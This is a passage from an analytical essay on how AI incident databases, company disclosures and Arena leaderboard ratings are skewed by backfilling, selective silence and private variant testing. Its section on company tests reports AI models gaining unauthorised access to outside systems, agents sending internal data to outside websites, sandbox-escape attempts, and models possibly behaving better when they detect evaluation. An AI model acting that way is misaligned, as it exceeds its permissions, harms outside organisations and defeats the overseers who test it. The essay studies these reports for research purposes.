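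Delays also differ by type of incident. Of the 41 incidents from 2025 that entered the database between May and July 2026, eight concerned false citations or quotations in court papers. Judges may take months to discover and punish these, while a robotaxi that blocks an ambulance can be in the news the same day. If court cases become a larger share of incidents, the average delay will lengthen even if the delay for each type stays the same.

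Researchers could measure these delays much better with dated snapshots of the AIID than with the AI Index totals. Paeth and colleagues note that anyone can download the snapshots. A researcher could compare them to find out when each incident entered the database, much as Jorion and Schwarz did for hedge funds, and then calculate separate factors for court cases, crashes and scams. Counting only the incidents that entered within a fixed period of happening, such as twelve months, would give incidents from every year the same amount of time to be added, though a change in the editors' pace would still distort the comparison.

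### Merged and corrected entries

Revisions can also lower a total, because editors merge duplicate entries. The increase of 26 incidents for 2023 between editions is a net figure, so it could reflect 26 additions, or 30 additions and four mergers. Atherton's roundups list new entries but not mergers or removals, so the estimate of 436 for 2025 is too high if the editors have since removed any of the incidents it counts.

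Correcting an incident's date can change the totals for two years. One entry concerns fake images of the broadcaster Gráinne Seoige, which reportedly circulated during Ireland's 2024 general election campaign, but the entry is dated 16 February 2025. If the editors changed the date to match the campaign, the incident would move from the 2025 total to the 2024 total.

Other dates are only approximate. Atherton's list for May to July 2026 has two entries dated 1 January 2020, one about a deepfake investment scam and one about dashcams that allegedly collected truckers' biometric data for years. The editors may have known only the year, or picked a date for the start of a long practice. Four more entries have no date, so a count by year would omit them. Atherton also warns that the editors may revise titles as they review older records, which could affect researchers who sort incidents by searching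 titles for particular words.

Scaling up the newest total from the OECD's monitor (AIM) to account for missing reports would probably make it less accurate. AIM's software gathers most articles within days, so its newest month is nearly complete right away. In the 2026 AI Index, AIM's highest monthly total is 435 incidents, for January 2026, the last full month covered. Late articles about an old event can also become new entries with recent dates, as happened with the Hugging Face break-in. Late news can therefore raise AIM's total for the current year, whereas it tends to raise the AIID's totals for past years.

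### The opposite bias from funds

Late additions to incident databases are failures, so a reader who sees the newest year's total before they arrive will think that fewer things went wrong than the database will eventually show. The total for 2023 rose from 123 to 149, so the earlier figure lacked 17% of the incidents in the revised one. Backfilling has the opposite effect on hedge fund records, making the funds look better, because managers tend to add past returns when those returns are good.

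Finance researchers delete backfilled returns, but deleting incidents that were added late would remove real harms from the record. Excluding late additions makes sense only when comparing yearly totals counted the same length of time after each year ended.

The incidents that AIID editors add late are not a random sample of the ones they missed, even though the editors, unlike fund managers, have no product to sell. Editors who search Croatian fact-checking sites will find fake medical advertisements that someone has already exposed, but they won't find an applicant whom a credit-scoring model unfairly turned down. Late additions can therefore make the total more complete while making the mix of harms less representative.

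## What AI companies disclose about their own tests and failures

For many AI failures, only employees of the company that built the model could publish anything. They see the model's test results, activity logs and the near misses that no journalist hears about. Since the early 1980s, economists have studied what outsiders should conclude when a seller who may have such information discloses nothing.

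### Silence as bad news

In 1981 Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately argued that a seller gains nothing by hiding a bad result, because buyers will assume that an undisclosed result is bad. Suppose that many developers have each tested a model for safety, with scores spread evenly from 0 to 100, and that a developer can withhold its score but cannot falsify it. If nobody publishes, buyers assume that every model has the average score, 50. Any developer with a score above 50 then does better by publishing. Once those developers have published, the remaining scores average 25, so every developer with a score above 25 publishes too. This continues until only a developer with a score of 0 has no reason to publish.

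Economists call this unravelling. It works only if buyers know that the developer has a result, can trust what it publishes and notice when something is missing, and if publishing costs the developer nothing. If it worked for AI, gaps in company disclosures would do little damage, since a reader could assume the worst score for each gap.

Ronald Dye showed in 1985 that unravelling stops early if some sellers have no information and outsiders cannot tell which ones. A silent developer may have a bad score or may never have run the test, and it's hard to prove that a result does not exist. Let q be the probability that a developer has tested its model. Developers publish scores above some threshold t, which equals the average score that buyers expect from a silent developer:

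t = [(1 − q) × 50 + q × (t ÷ 100) × (t ÷ 2)] ÷ [(1 − q) + q × (t ÷ 100)]

The untested models average 50. Of the tested ones, a fraction t ÷ 100 score below the threshold, and these average t ÷ 2. The solution is

t = 100 × √(1 − q) ÷ (1 + √(1 − q))

The table applies this to 100 developers whose models have a true average score of 50.

| Chance that a developer has tested | Threshold | Publish | Hide a score | Have no score | Average published score |
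|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 41 | 29 | 21 | 50 | 71 |
| 75% | 33 | 50 | 25 | 25 | 67 |
| 99% | 9 | 90 | 9 | 1 | 55 |
| 100% | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 50 |

In the second row, a reader who averages the published scores gets 67 and overrates the industry by 17 points. A more careful reader assigns 33 to every silent developer, which is right on average but wrong for nearly all of them. It overrates the 25 that are hiding a score, which average 17, and underrates the 25 that never tested, which average 50.

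Developers may have other reasons to withhold bad news. Chincholikar and Chawla (2026), in *The AI incident disclosure shadow*, list several from the economic literature, including concern for reputation and the risk of giving competitors useful information. A developer that described exactly how it had caught a model misbehaving might help its rivals or people who want to misuse the model.

### Blank cells in the benchmark tables

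The theory predicts that developers will disclose most where everyone assumes they have run the test. Stanford HAI's tables of reported results broadly fit this prediction. Each table covers seven models and nine tests. Developers had reported 36 of the 63 possible results in the capability table and five of 63 in the table on safety and responsible behaviour.

The capability table is nearly complete only for the leading models. GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 and Claude Opus 4.5 each have eight of the nine results, while Llama 4 Maverick and Mistral 3 Large have three each and Grok 4.1 has none. In the safety table, three of the five results belong to Claude Opus 4.5, and Gemini 3 has none. A developer that left out its score on a famous science or coding test would invite questions, but few buyers would notice a missing score on MakeMePay, which measures whether a model can persuade another model to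 give it money.

A blank can have causes other than a bad score. Some properties are hard to score in a standard way. Stanford HAI points out that a measure of fairness suited to a hiring tool may not suit a clinic. Some developers probably left a blank because they thought the public test was out of date. Outsiders can't tell these cases from the one Dye described, in which somebody decided not to publish a bad score.

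The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores developers out of 100 on how much they disclose. The average score was 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and 40 in 2025. Stanford HAI concludes that AI companies became less transparent, with major gaps on training data, computing resources and the effects of models after release. But the 2025 edition added new questions and scored Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI for the first time, so part of the fall may be due to these changes. For example, if ten companies average 58 and an index adds four that score 15, the average drops to about 46 even if no company discloses less than before. Comparing only the companies and questions that appear in both the 2024 and 2025 editions would remove this effect.

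Developers also describe risks in model cards, the short documents released with a model. In *AI Model Risk Catalog*, Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues (2025) analysed nearly 460,000 model cards from Hugging Face and extracted about 3,000 distinct mentions of risk. They compared these with a catalogue of risks from academic research and with the AI Incident Database (AIID). Developers concentrated on technical problems such as bias, and both developers and academics paid little attention to fraud and manipulation, which are common among incidents in the AIID. The AIID may overstate how common fraud is, because its editors have searched hard for deepfake scams. Even so, the gap is plausible, because developers can measure a model's errors more easily than they can see how other people later use it.

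### Failures that the companies had not found

How much a company knows about its AI failures depends heavily on how hard it looks, whereas in Dye's model a company's knowledge is a matter of chance. On 30 July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but someone had misconfigured the test environment. Anthropic found the incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts of test runs in which it believed the model could have reached the internet.

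The search missed some transcripts. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), staff came across them in August while collecting material for the evaluator METR, and found a fourth incident, from January. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had its model Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. The review found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity.

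For about seven months, Anthropic could not have disclosed the fourth incident because it had not discovered it. The discovery might have taken longer if METR had not needed the transcripts. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) describes a similar pattern across the industry. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, developers quickly identified similar incidents at other firms that nobody had previously discovered or disclosed. The sudden cluster of disclosures in late summer therefore occurred at least partly because developers had begun searching for incidents at about the same time.

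Outsiders found some failures before the developers announced them. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* attributes the public's knowledge of recent incidents to independent researchers, the AI firms, companies that rogue agents had breached, and government evaluators. A developer gains much less from staying silent when the victim can publish the story anyway. No outsider sees the failures that stay inside a company's own systems, so the public record of them is presumably the least complete.

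News reports in September 2026 revealed a gap between the incidents AI companies were investigating and those they had disclosed. *Scoop* (Mills, 2026), an Axios news report published on 26 September, cited unnamed sources who said that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents. The day before, according to *AI* (Parekh, 2026), OpenAI had disclosed dozens of incidents in which its agents sent internal data to outside websites.

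The two numbers count different things, so their ratio of about one to a thousand is not the share of incidents the public knew about. Mills's total includes unsuccessful attempts to get around safeguards and some cases from red-teaming, and most of the cases in it were not known to have caused harm outside the companies. OpenAI's dozens of cases all involved data that had left its systems.

The total also depends heavily on what counts as one incident. Parekh cites a report that OpenAI's agents accessed a United Nations trade data site more than 16,000 times between April and June. An analyst could count that as one incident or as 16,000, and the second choice alone would put the total in the tens of thousands. Mills's report is good evidence that the companies had far more to examine than they had published, but it doesn't give a number comparable with the AIID's.

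### Known incidents missing from company filings

A company can also leave out an event that is already public. Chincholikar and Chawla tested how often this happens in American securities filings. They took the 1,389 incidents dated 2019 to 2026 from a July 2026 snapshot of the AIID and could link 307 of them to 21 companies listed in the United States. They searched each company's annual reports, quarterly reports and notices of major events from the 12 months after each incident.

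| What the filings contained | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| A description of the incident itself | 4 | 1.3% |
| Only a related legal consequence, such as a lawsuit | 3 | 1.0% |
| General language about that kind of technology or harm | 278 | 90.6% |
| Nothing related | 22 | 7.2% |

The result is close to that of Allmendinger and colleagues, who found that companies had reported fewer than 2% of a larger set of incidents. To check whether their keyword searches had missed anything, Chincholikar and Chawla read every relevant filing in full for 40 of the 300 incidents without a specific disclosure and found no overlooked cases.

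Of the 278 incidents with general language, only 84 had a passage that covered both the technology and the type of harm. The rest had language that covered just one of the two. For example, a company whose driver-assistance system had been involved in a crash might have warned investors about physical safety without connecting the warning to software.

Such warnings have become much more common. *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* (2025), which covers more than 30,000 filings from over 7,000 companies, reports that the share of companies mentioning AI risk rose from 4% in 2020 to more than 43% in 2024, though often in generic terms. Lawyers can add these mentions without anything having gone wrong, so the rise is not a measure of AI failures.

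Companies can leave out AI incidents without breaking the law, because securities rules mostly require them to report what a reasonable investor would consider important. A biased advertisement or a wrong answer from a chatbot seldom is. The incidents they did report tended to involve large sums or formal legal action. Zillow, a property company, reported an effect of about $304 million, and General Motors reported about $478 million connected with its robotaxi business, Cruise.

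Whether a company discloses an incident may depend more on the company's size than on the harm. Alphabet, Meta, Tesla, Microsoft and Amazon accounted for 254 of the 307 incidents, and their filings had a specific or legal disclosure for three of them. The other 16 companies disclosed four out of 53. A loss that would dominate a small company's annual report can be too small to mention in Alphabet's. But there were only seven disclosures, so a few more cases could easily change this difference. Companies disclosed two of the 42 severe incidents and four of the 215 limited ones, which is also too few to show whether they disclose severe incidents more often.

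The filings study starts from incidents that were already public, so its 2% is not the share of all AI failures that companies disclose. Chincholikar and Chawla excluded 243 incidents, probably including many of OpenAI's, because they involved private companies. They also did not search press releases, company blogs or system cards, where AI developers publish most of what they say about their models.

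### Evidence that only a reviewer saw

Outside reviewers sometimes see both what a company publishes and what it withholds. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) compared the two for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic had concluded that, as of July 2026, there was a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models, meaning their pursuit of aims the developer did not intend. The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because the models were not capable enough to do such harm, but they called its report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

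The internal version of the report contained examples that Anthropic had left out of the public one, and these led the reviewers to think that the company's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. The withheld evidence was less favorable to the company than the published evidence, as Grossman and Milgrom would expect. The review was fairly light and relied entirely on Anthropic's own report, so the reviewers could not look for problems that the company had missed or not written down. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but removed nothing.

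A second METR project, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that this confidential material might help other developers speed up their own work. Anthropic could plausibly have withheld the evidence for that reason whatever it showed, so readers can't assume that the missing parts are unfavourable.

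*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a smaller omission on the same subject. Anthropic told the public in August that AI was making its research faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher, although it thought the estimate was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private indicators. The public statement was consistent with Anthropic's estimate, but readers could reasonably have taken it to mean 1.3 or 1.5.

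Selection affects these reviews too. METR's criticisms of Anthropic are public because Anthropic gave METR access. If a rival has weaker monitoring but has never given a reviewer access, the public record will contain no equivalent criticism of it.

### Red-team rates and ordinary use

The missing information described so far has mostly been unfavourable, but readers can also take a published failure rate as worse than it is. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the model tried to escape its sandbox, a closed test environment, in 1.5% of runs in one set of tests. Mills explains that these were adversarial experiments in which the model could not complete the task without escaping.

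The expected number of such attempts in ordinary use is

tasks × share of tasks that create the same situation × rate of attempts in that situation

Suppose that people give the model 100 million tasks and that one in 10,000 is impossible to complete inside the sandbox. If the model tries to escape in 1.5% of those 10,000 impossible tasks, as it did in the tests, it will make 150 attempts. Applying the 1.5% to every task would instead give 1.5 million. The system card reports only the 1.5%, and the share of tasks that are impossible is extremely hard to estimate because it depends on what millions of users ask for.

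The rate is not a safe upper limit either. A model may behave better if it can tell that it is being tested, and Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that models may notice evaluations more often than the company believes. Repetition also raises the chance of at least one failure. If a model has a 1.5% chance of trying to escape each time it faces an obstacle, and 100 agents face the same obstacle independently, the chance that at least one tries is 1 − 0.985¹⁰⁰, or about 78%.

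Test conditions can change how safe a model appears. Stanford HAI notes that several leading models earned ratings of "Good" or "Very Good" on AILuminate, a standard safety benchmark, under normal use, but every model did worse when testers used prompts designed to defeat its safeguards. Both results are accurate, and a company could publish whichever it preferred.

Some reported rates are much higher than 1.5%. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, gave Anthropic's Mythos 5 a cybersecurity challenge in which it had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs, or 21%, the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations. AISI had deliberately given it internet access, and the usual safeguards against cyber misuse were off.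 This test and the Opus 5.5 test differed in the task, the access and the behaviour they counted, so the two rates don't show that Mythos 5 is 14 times as dangerous as Opus 5.5.

A company that tests its models more will find more failures. Suppose two developers have identical models that misbehave in 1.5% of adversarial runs. One performs 400,000 runs and publishes all 6,000 failures, while the other performs 4,000, finds 60 and publishes nothing. A journalist counting known failures would report 6,000 against zero. If the first developer also wrote harder tests, its failure rate would rise and it would look even worse. Mills's sources say that Anthropic and other companies conduct hundreds of thousands of test runs or more, so even rare misbehaviour adds up to a large total.

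In the simple version of disclosure theory, buyers reward a developer for publishing a result that is better than they feared. But if a developer publishes a figure of 1.5% and buyers assume that a competitor that published nothing has a figure of zero, the developer is better off not publishing.

### What a usable disclosure states

Readers need the number of runs to judge any failure rate. If a test finds no failures in n independent runs, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 ÷ n, with 95% confidence. Chincholikar and Chawla's check of 40 incidents found no missed disclosures, so the true share of misses could be up to about 7%. The same limit applies to a developer that reports no failures in 40 runs. If it reported none in 40,000, the rate under those conditions would probably be below one in 13,000. Nine failures in 43 runs are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about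 11% to 35%.

Readers also need to know how the company chose the cases. Anthropic's first search found three incidents in 141,000 transcripts, or one in 47,000. Its later search found the same three and one more in 481 million transcripts, or one in about 120 million, a rate some 2,500 times lower. Most of the additional transcripts presumably came from runs in which the model never had a chance to reach an outside system. Someone who wants to know how a model behaves when it is accidentally connected to the internet would need to divide by the number of runs with such a connection.

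The table compares how much readers can learn from four of the published figures about each of these points.

| Figure | Number of runs | How cases were chosen | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5: unsanctioned actions in 21% of runs | 43 | One cybersecurity challenge, with internet access and without the usual safeguards | Any measure of ordinary use |
| Opus 5.5: escape attempts in 1.5% of runs | Not in Mills's report | Tasks that the model could not finish inside the sandbox | How often such tasks arise in ordinary use |
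| Anthropic: four incidents | About 481 million transcripts | Scan for internet access, then review of 9.2 million by Claude | Number of less severe cases |
| Axios: tens of thousands of incidents | "Hundreds of thousands" or more | Unnamed sources, tests and real events combined | Separate totals for attempts, successes and harm |

Describing what went wrong requires more than a failure rate. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) recommends that developers keep an agent's activity logs, system documentation and details of the tools it used, and make them available to investigators. Public databases seldom contain an agent's written reasoning or browsing history, because companies choose what to share and such records may be sensitive. Developers may also need these records themselves. After an April 2025 update made GPT-4o excessively flattering, OpenAI could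 say only that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial, may have combined to cause the problem.

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, doubts that better reporting of current tests would be enough. Researchers have no settled way to measure whether a powerful model might try to undermine human control, and a good score on an alignment benchmark may mean only that training taught the model to do well on the benchmark. Companies also do not make standardised claims about risk that an outsider could show to be false. If Cotra is right, complete figures on runs and conditions would let readers compare tests properly but not judge whether the tests measure the right thing.

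Companies will still withhold some evidence for commercial or security reasons, but they can say what kind of evidence it is. METR's assessment of Anthropic's research included a table of the important evidence that METR could and could not discuss, and METR had the right to say whether its findings depended on redacted material. Dye's argument depends on readers doubting whether a withheld result exists, and a list like this removes that doubt. Readers who know that a result exists can ask why they may not see it, and can judge the company less favorably if it has no good answer.

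## Private trials and removed models on leaderboards

Developers have less control over a test when an outsider runs it and publishes the scores, but they can still choose which version of a model to enter. The organisers choose which models to keep testing. Both choices have caused disputes at Arena, the voting site that began as Chatbot Arena in 2023 and was later called LMArena.

### From votes to ratings

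A visitor to Arena types a prompt, sees answers from two unnamed models, and votes for one of them, for a tie, or for "both are bad". *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) explains that the site chooses the two models and reveals their names only after the vote. Arena calls each contest a battle.

Arena turns the votes into ratings with the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical formula from 1952 that people also use to rank athletes and computer-game players. Each AI model has one rating, and the chance that model A beats model B depends only on d, which is A's rating minus B's:

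P(A beats B) = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−d ÷ 400))

Two models with equal ratings each win half of their battles against each other. A lead of 10 points raises the higher-rated model's share to 51.4%, a lead of 100 to 64%, and a lead of 400 to 91%. Arena's software finds the ratings that make the recorded votes most probable. It can also compare models that have never been paired. For example, if A leads B by 100 points and B leads C by 100, then A leads C by 200 and should win 76% of their battles.

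The formula fits some pairs of models better than others. Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, tested it on 1.8 million votes and found that votes between versions of the same model were 1.37 times as decisive as the formula predicts. A developer comparing a new version with the old one would therefore see too small a gap. But correcting for this hardly changed the order of the leaderboard.

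Random error matters more to a model's rank. When a model faces opponents of about its own strength, the standard error of its rating is roughly 347 divided by the square root of the number of votes, or 11 points after 1,000 votes and 6.3 after 3,000. In March 2026, *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (Hays, Li and colleagues) reported that the top model won only 58% of its battles with the model in 20th place. By the rating formula, that is a lead of 56 points, or about three points per place.

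### Twenty-seven trials before Llama 4

Arena lets developers test unreleased models under code names. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examines how developers used this arrangement. It combines several data sources covering about 2 million battles and 243 public models from 42 developers. Eight of its thirteen authors worked at Cohere, whose models compete on Arena.

Arena had removed the private trials from the data it released. To find them, the researchers ran a script that collected 5,864 battles between January and March 2025 and prompted the models for their identity. Responses from models with code names such as "kronus" and "sparrow" identified them as Llama models trained by Meta. The researchers counted 27 private variants from Meta on the main leaderboard in the run-up to Llama 4's release, and another 16 on the image leaderboard. Google had ten private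 models, Amazon had seven, and academic laboratories had none.

A model's answer about who made it can be wrong, and the researchers could not identify the developers of 14 other models. They also collected their data just before a big Meta launch, so Meta's count may have been unusually high. More importantly, they couldn't see the private variants' ratings, so they could show that Meta had 27 chances to pick a high score but not how Meta chose.

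The model that Meta entered publicly caused a separate controversy. According to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*, Meta's Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental came second, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Users then noticed that the Llama 4 they could download lacked the chatty, emoji-filled answers that had won the votes. Willison (2025) quotes the leaderboard's operators as saying that Meta should have made it clearer that the model was customised for human preference. The operators published more than 2,000 of the model's head-to-head battles and added the downloadable version to the site.

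### The best of N scores

Suppose that a developer enters several identical copies of a model and publishes only the highest rating. Each rating equals the true one plus a random error, and the highest will usually be one with a positive error. With two copies,

highest rating = average of the two + half the gap between them

The average is correct in the long run, so the expected excess is half the expected gap. If the errors are normally distributed with standard error s, the expected gap is 2s ÷ √π, or 1.13s, and the excess is 0.56s.

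For N copies, let Φ(x) be the chance that one copy's error is below x standard errors. The chance that all N errors are below x is Φ(x) to the power N, if the errors are independent. The average of the highest error, in standard errors, is then

m(N) = ∫ x × N × φ(x) × Φ(x)^(N − 1) dx

where φ is the height of the bell curve and the integral covers all values of x. The table gives the results, with the equivalent in Arena points.

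| Copies tested | Excess in standard errors | Points, with 1,000 votes each | Points, with 3,000 votes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 6 | 4 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 17 | 10 |
| 27 | 2.00 | 22 | 13 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 25 | 14 |

If adjacent places are three points apart, a developer that tested 27 identical copies with 3,000 votes each could expect to gain about four places by luck alone. Singh and colleagues use a simpler formula, s × √(2 ln N), which gives an upper bound on the expected gain in points. For 50 copies, this bound is almost 18 points.

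"The Leaderboard Illusion" also reports a test on the real Chatbot Arena site. In March 2025, researchers entered two identical copies of Cohere's Aya-Vision-8B without telling the operators they were identical. One scored 1069 and the other 1052, with four other models in between. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points, so chance could easily produce a gap of 17. The researchers then entered two different versions of the larger Aya-Vision-32B, which scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models in between. That gap is roughly twice its standard error, so voters probably did prefer one version to the other.

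### Luck and real improvement

Developers seldom test identical copies. Their variants usually differ in training data or settings, so the one with the highest score is likely to be better as well as luckier. If the variants' true ratings have a standard deviation of t, the expected gain from publishing the best of N has two parts:

real gain = m(N) × t² ÷ √(t² + s²)

illusory gain = m(N) × s² ÷ √(t² + s²)

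The next table applies this to 27 variants with 3,000 votes each.

| Standard deviation of true ratings | Total gain | Real | Illusory |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 13 | 0 | 13 |
| 5 points | 16 | 6 | 10 |
| 20 points | 42 | 38 | 4 |

The more the variants differ, the more a developer gains from testing them, and the less of the gain is luck.

In one simulation, Singh and colleagues drew variants with an average rating of 1200 and found that the best of 20 scored about 50 points above the average. (A summary box in the same paper instead gives about 100 points for ten variants.) A gain of 50 points from 20 variants implies that the measured ratings had a standard deviation of about 27 points. If each variant had 3,000 votes, about 47 of the 50 points would reflect a real difference in quality rather than luck in the voting. In another simulation, a developer whose models were weaker on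 average overtook a stronger competitor by testing several and entering the best. This can also happen without luck in the voting, because the best of several weaker models can be better than a single model from a stronger group.

To separate the real gain from the illusory one, the operators can collect new votes on the chosen variant and ignore those from the trial. The lucky error in the trial does not carry over, so on average the rating falls by the illusory gain. In the last row of the table, the gain would fall from 42 points to 38, while in the first row it would disappear. If the operators add the new votes to the old ones instead, the illusory gain shrinks more slowly. An equal number of new votes halves it, and nine times as many reduce it to a tenth.

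A single retest may not show whether luck raised a model's first rating. With 3,000 votes each time, the difference between the two ratings has a standard error of 9 points, so a model could drop 13 points by chance. Averaging the drops in many models' ratings after release would give a better estimate of how much private trials inflate ratings through luck.

Llama 4's leaderboard score was misleading because it belonged to a customised version that the public could not download. Voters did prefer that version's answers, so retesting it would not have caught the problem, and only a test of the released version could show the difference.

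Hays and colleagues agree that fresh votes remove the advantage from private selection, but they found that a developer can still exploit luck by publicly releasing several near-identical models, each with its own votes. In simulations based on Arena's ratings from 1 January 2026, some models rose seven or more places when their developer added one copy. The gains were larger on leaderboards with fewer votes per pair of models. Hays and colleagues propose that developers rank their own models, and that no model may score higher than one its developer ranked above it. The developer would then have to choose its favourite without knowing which copy will be lucky.

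### Unequal votes and data

The number of votes differed greatly between developers. One Google model appeared in 52 of 152 battles (34%) on its busiest day in the sample, and an OpenAI model also reached 34%. The highest daily rate was 22% for xAI, 18% for Meta and 3.3% for Reka, a small startup.

These maximums exaggerate the differences, because Singh and colleagues took each developer's highest rate across all its models and days. Google had about 25 models in the sample and Reka had one, so Google had many more chances of an unusually high figure. With about 150 battles a day, however, a typical rate of 10% could not reach 34% by chance.

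The totals are more reliable. OpenAI received an estimated 20.4% of all the data from the site and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models, which anyone can download, received an estimated 29.7% combined. Another 41 fully open-source models received an estimated 8.9%.

More votes make a rating more precise, and the prompts that come with them are useful for training. Visitors often ask the same things. In January 2025, 7.3% of the prompts that Cohere's models had received in December appeared again word for word. The researchers trained three versions of a small model that differed only in how much of the training data came from Arena. They measured how often each version beat Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from the site, with GPT-4o as the judge.

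| Share of training data from Arena | Wins on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU, a general knowledge test |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate rose by 112% in relative terms, while the MMLU score fell slightly. Arena data apparently made the model better at the kinds of requests people make on Arena, with no sign of wider improvement. A developer whose customers make similar requests might reasonably want that. But a reader who treats the Arena rating as a measure of general ability would overrate the model.

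### Retired models

Arena also stops showing older models to voters. Singh and colleagues found that 205 of the 243 public models took part in almost no battles between 3 March and 23 April 2025, although the site's code listed only 47 as retired. They describe all 205 as silently removed, but some must be among the 47, since the two groups add up to more than 243. The paper's percentages for each licence type suggest that about 167 were removed without notice. Nearly 90% of the open models were inactive, compared with 80% of the proprietary ones.

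Arena keeps a retired model's old votes in its calculation, whereas early hedge fund databases deleted the histories of dead funds. But a retired model's rating can become outdated when the mix of prompts changes. Between April 2023 and January 2025, the share of prompts in languages other than English rose from 23.9% to 43.5%. The share in Russian rose from 1% to 15.7% by December 2024. A model that is good at Russian but retired in 2023 would have a rating based almost entirely on other languages.

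Removing a model can also change the ratings of those that remain. Singh and colleagues simulated 2,000 battles among four models, A to D. Most of the first 1,000 battles involved one type of task, and most of the rest involved another. When they retired D halfway through, B and C ranked higher than if D had stayed, and A ranked lower.

The next table shows why. It uses their win rates but simplifies the simulation so that each half has only one type of task. The last two columns convert the average win rate against D into a lead in points.

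| Model | Wins against D, first task | Wins against D, second task | Lead over D if it stays | Lead over D if it retires halfway |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 80% | 147 | 70 |
| B | 90% | 20% | 35 | 382 |
| C | 70% | 10% | −70 | 147 |

D is weak at the first task and strong at the second. If D stays on the leaderboard, B loses most of its later battles against D, and its lead shrinks to 35 points. If D is retired, B permanently keeps the benefit of its easy early wins. Based only on results against D, A would be 112 points ahead of B if D stays and 312 points behind if D is retired. Battles between A and B reduce this distortion but cannot eliminate it, because the software has to fit one set of ratings to all the votes.

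Retiring models can also leave groups of models with too few opponents in common. If no model in one group has been compared with a model in another, the votes contain no information about which group is better. In a second simulation, sparse connections between models led to a wrong ranking, but the researchers did not show that Arena's models had actually split into unconnected groups.

Arena says it reweights votes so that unequal sampling does not bias the scores. Reweighting can compensate when two models have met in only a few battles, but it can't show how a retired model would have done on prompts submitted after its removal, because there are no votes to reweight.

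The prompts changed again in 2026. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* records that since March the site has turned 10% of its ordinary chats into battles, and that it began counting these votes on 12 May. The site planned to add the earlier votes over the following month. The new battles have longer and harder prompts, with more coding. Models that retired before March have none of these votes, so their ratings are based on an easier mix of prompts. The operators found and corrected two other biases in the new data, one in favour of the answer on the left and one in favour of models from the same company as the model used earlier in the chat.

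### The operators' reply

Arena's operators rejected most of the claims in *The Leaderboard Illusion* in a point-by-point statement. Their strongest objection was that the researchers had chosen the spread of the ratings in their simulation arbitrarily, and that this choice determined the simulated gain. Arena's own analysis put the gain from luck at about 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes, close to the 14 in the table above, and found that this gain falls to zero as new votes arrive. A technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, added that the simulation confused luck with real differences between variants, and that helping developers find their best model is part of a benchmark's purpose.

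The operators were right that luck is a small part of a 50-point gain. But even if the gain is entirely real, a developer that knows it may test 27 variants has an advantage over one that enters its first attempt. In a statement quoted by The Decoder, the operators called it "a positive thing" if private tests help models suit millions of people's preferences.

Arena's maintainers replied that the margins of error for the two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B overlapped, so there was no evidence that the copies differed in quality. Both sides accept the scores but disagree about how readers will interpret them. Hays and colleagues note that Arena did not allow ties in its ranking in early 2026. A reader who looks only at the ranks will see two identical models several places apart.

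The operators also denied favouring large companies. Arena said any developer could submit as many private variants as the site could handle, and that large laboratories submitted more because they made more models. It had tested nine variants for Cohere since January 2025, two to three times as many as for xAI or OpenAI. But Singh and colleagues say Cohere had never used private testing before it entered variants for their study, which weakens this evidence.

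The researchers called private testing an unstated policy. The operators replied that they had published rules for it on 1 March 2024. They also promised to state explicitly that every developer may test multiple variants, which suggests that the earlier rules had left this unclear.

The paper and the leaderboard's operators have similar figures for open models, despite their dispute. The operators objected to a figure of 8.8%, saying that the true share was 40.9%. But 8.8% is close to the paper's figure for fully open-source models alone. Adding the paper's figure for open-weight models gives 38.6%, and the small remaining gap could come from different dates or methods.

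The 112% gain from training on Arena data was measured on ArenaHard, which the operators pointed out is a fixed set of 500 prompts with an AI judge and no human voters. This is a fair limit on the finding. The researchers chose ArenaHard because its results had closely matched Arena's in earlier work, but the match might not hold for a model trained on similar prompts.

The operators did not dispute that they show some models more often than others. They said they favour the best models, whoever makes them, to give visitors a better experience. They also did not dispute the number of retired models, and they promised to mark retirements clearly.

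### The rules in 2026

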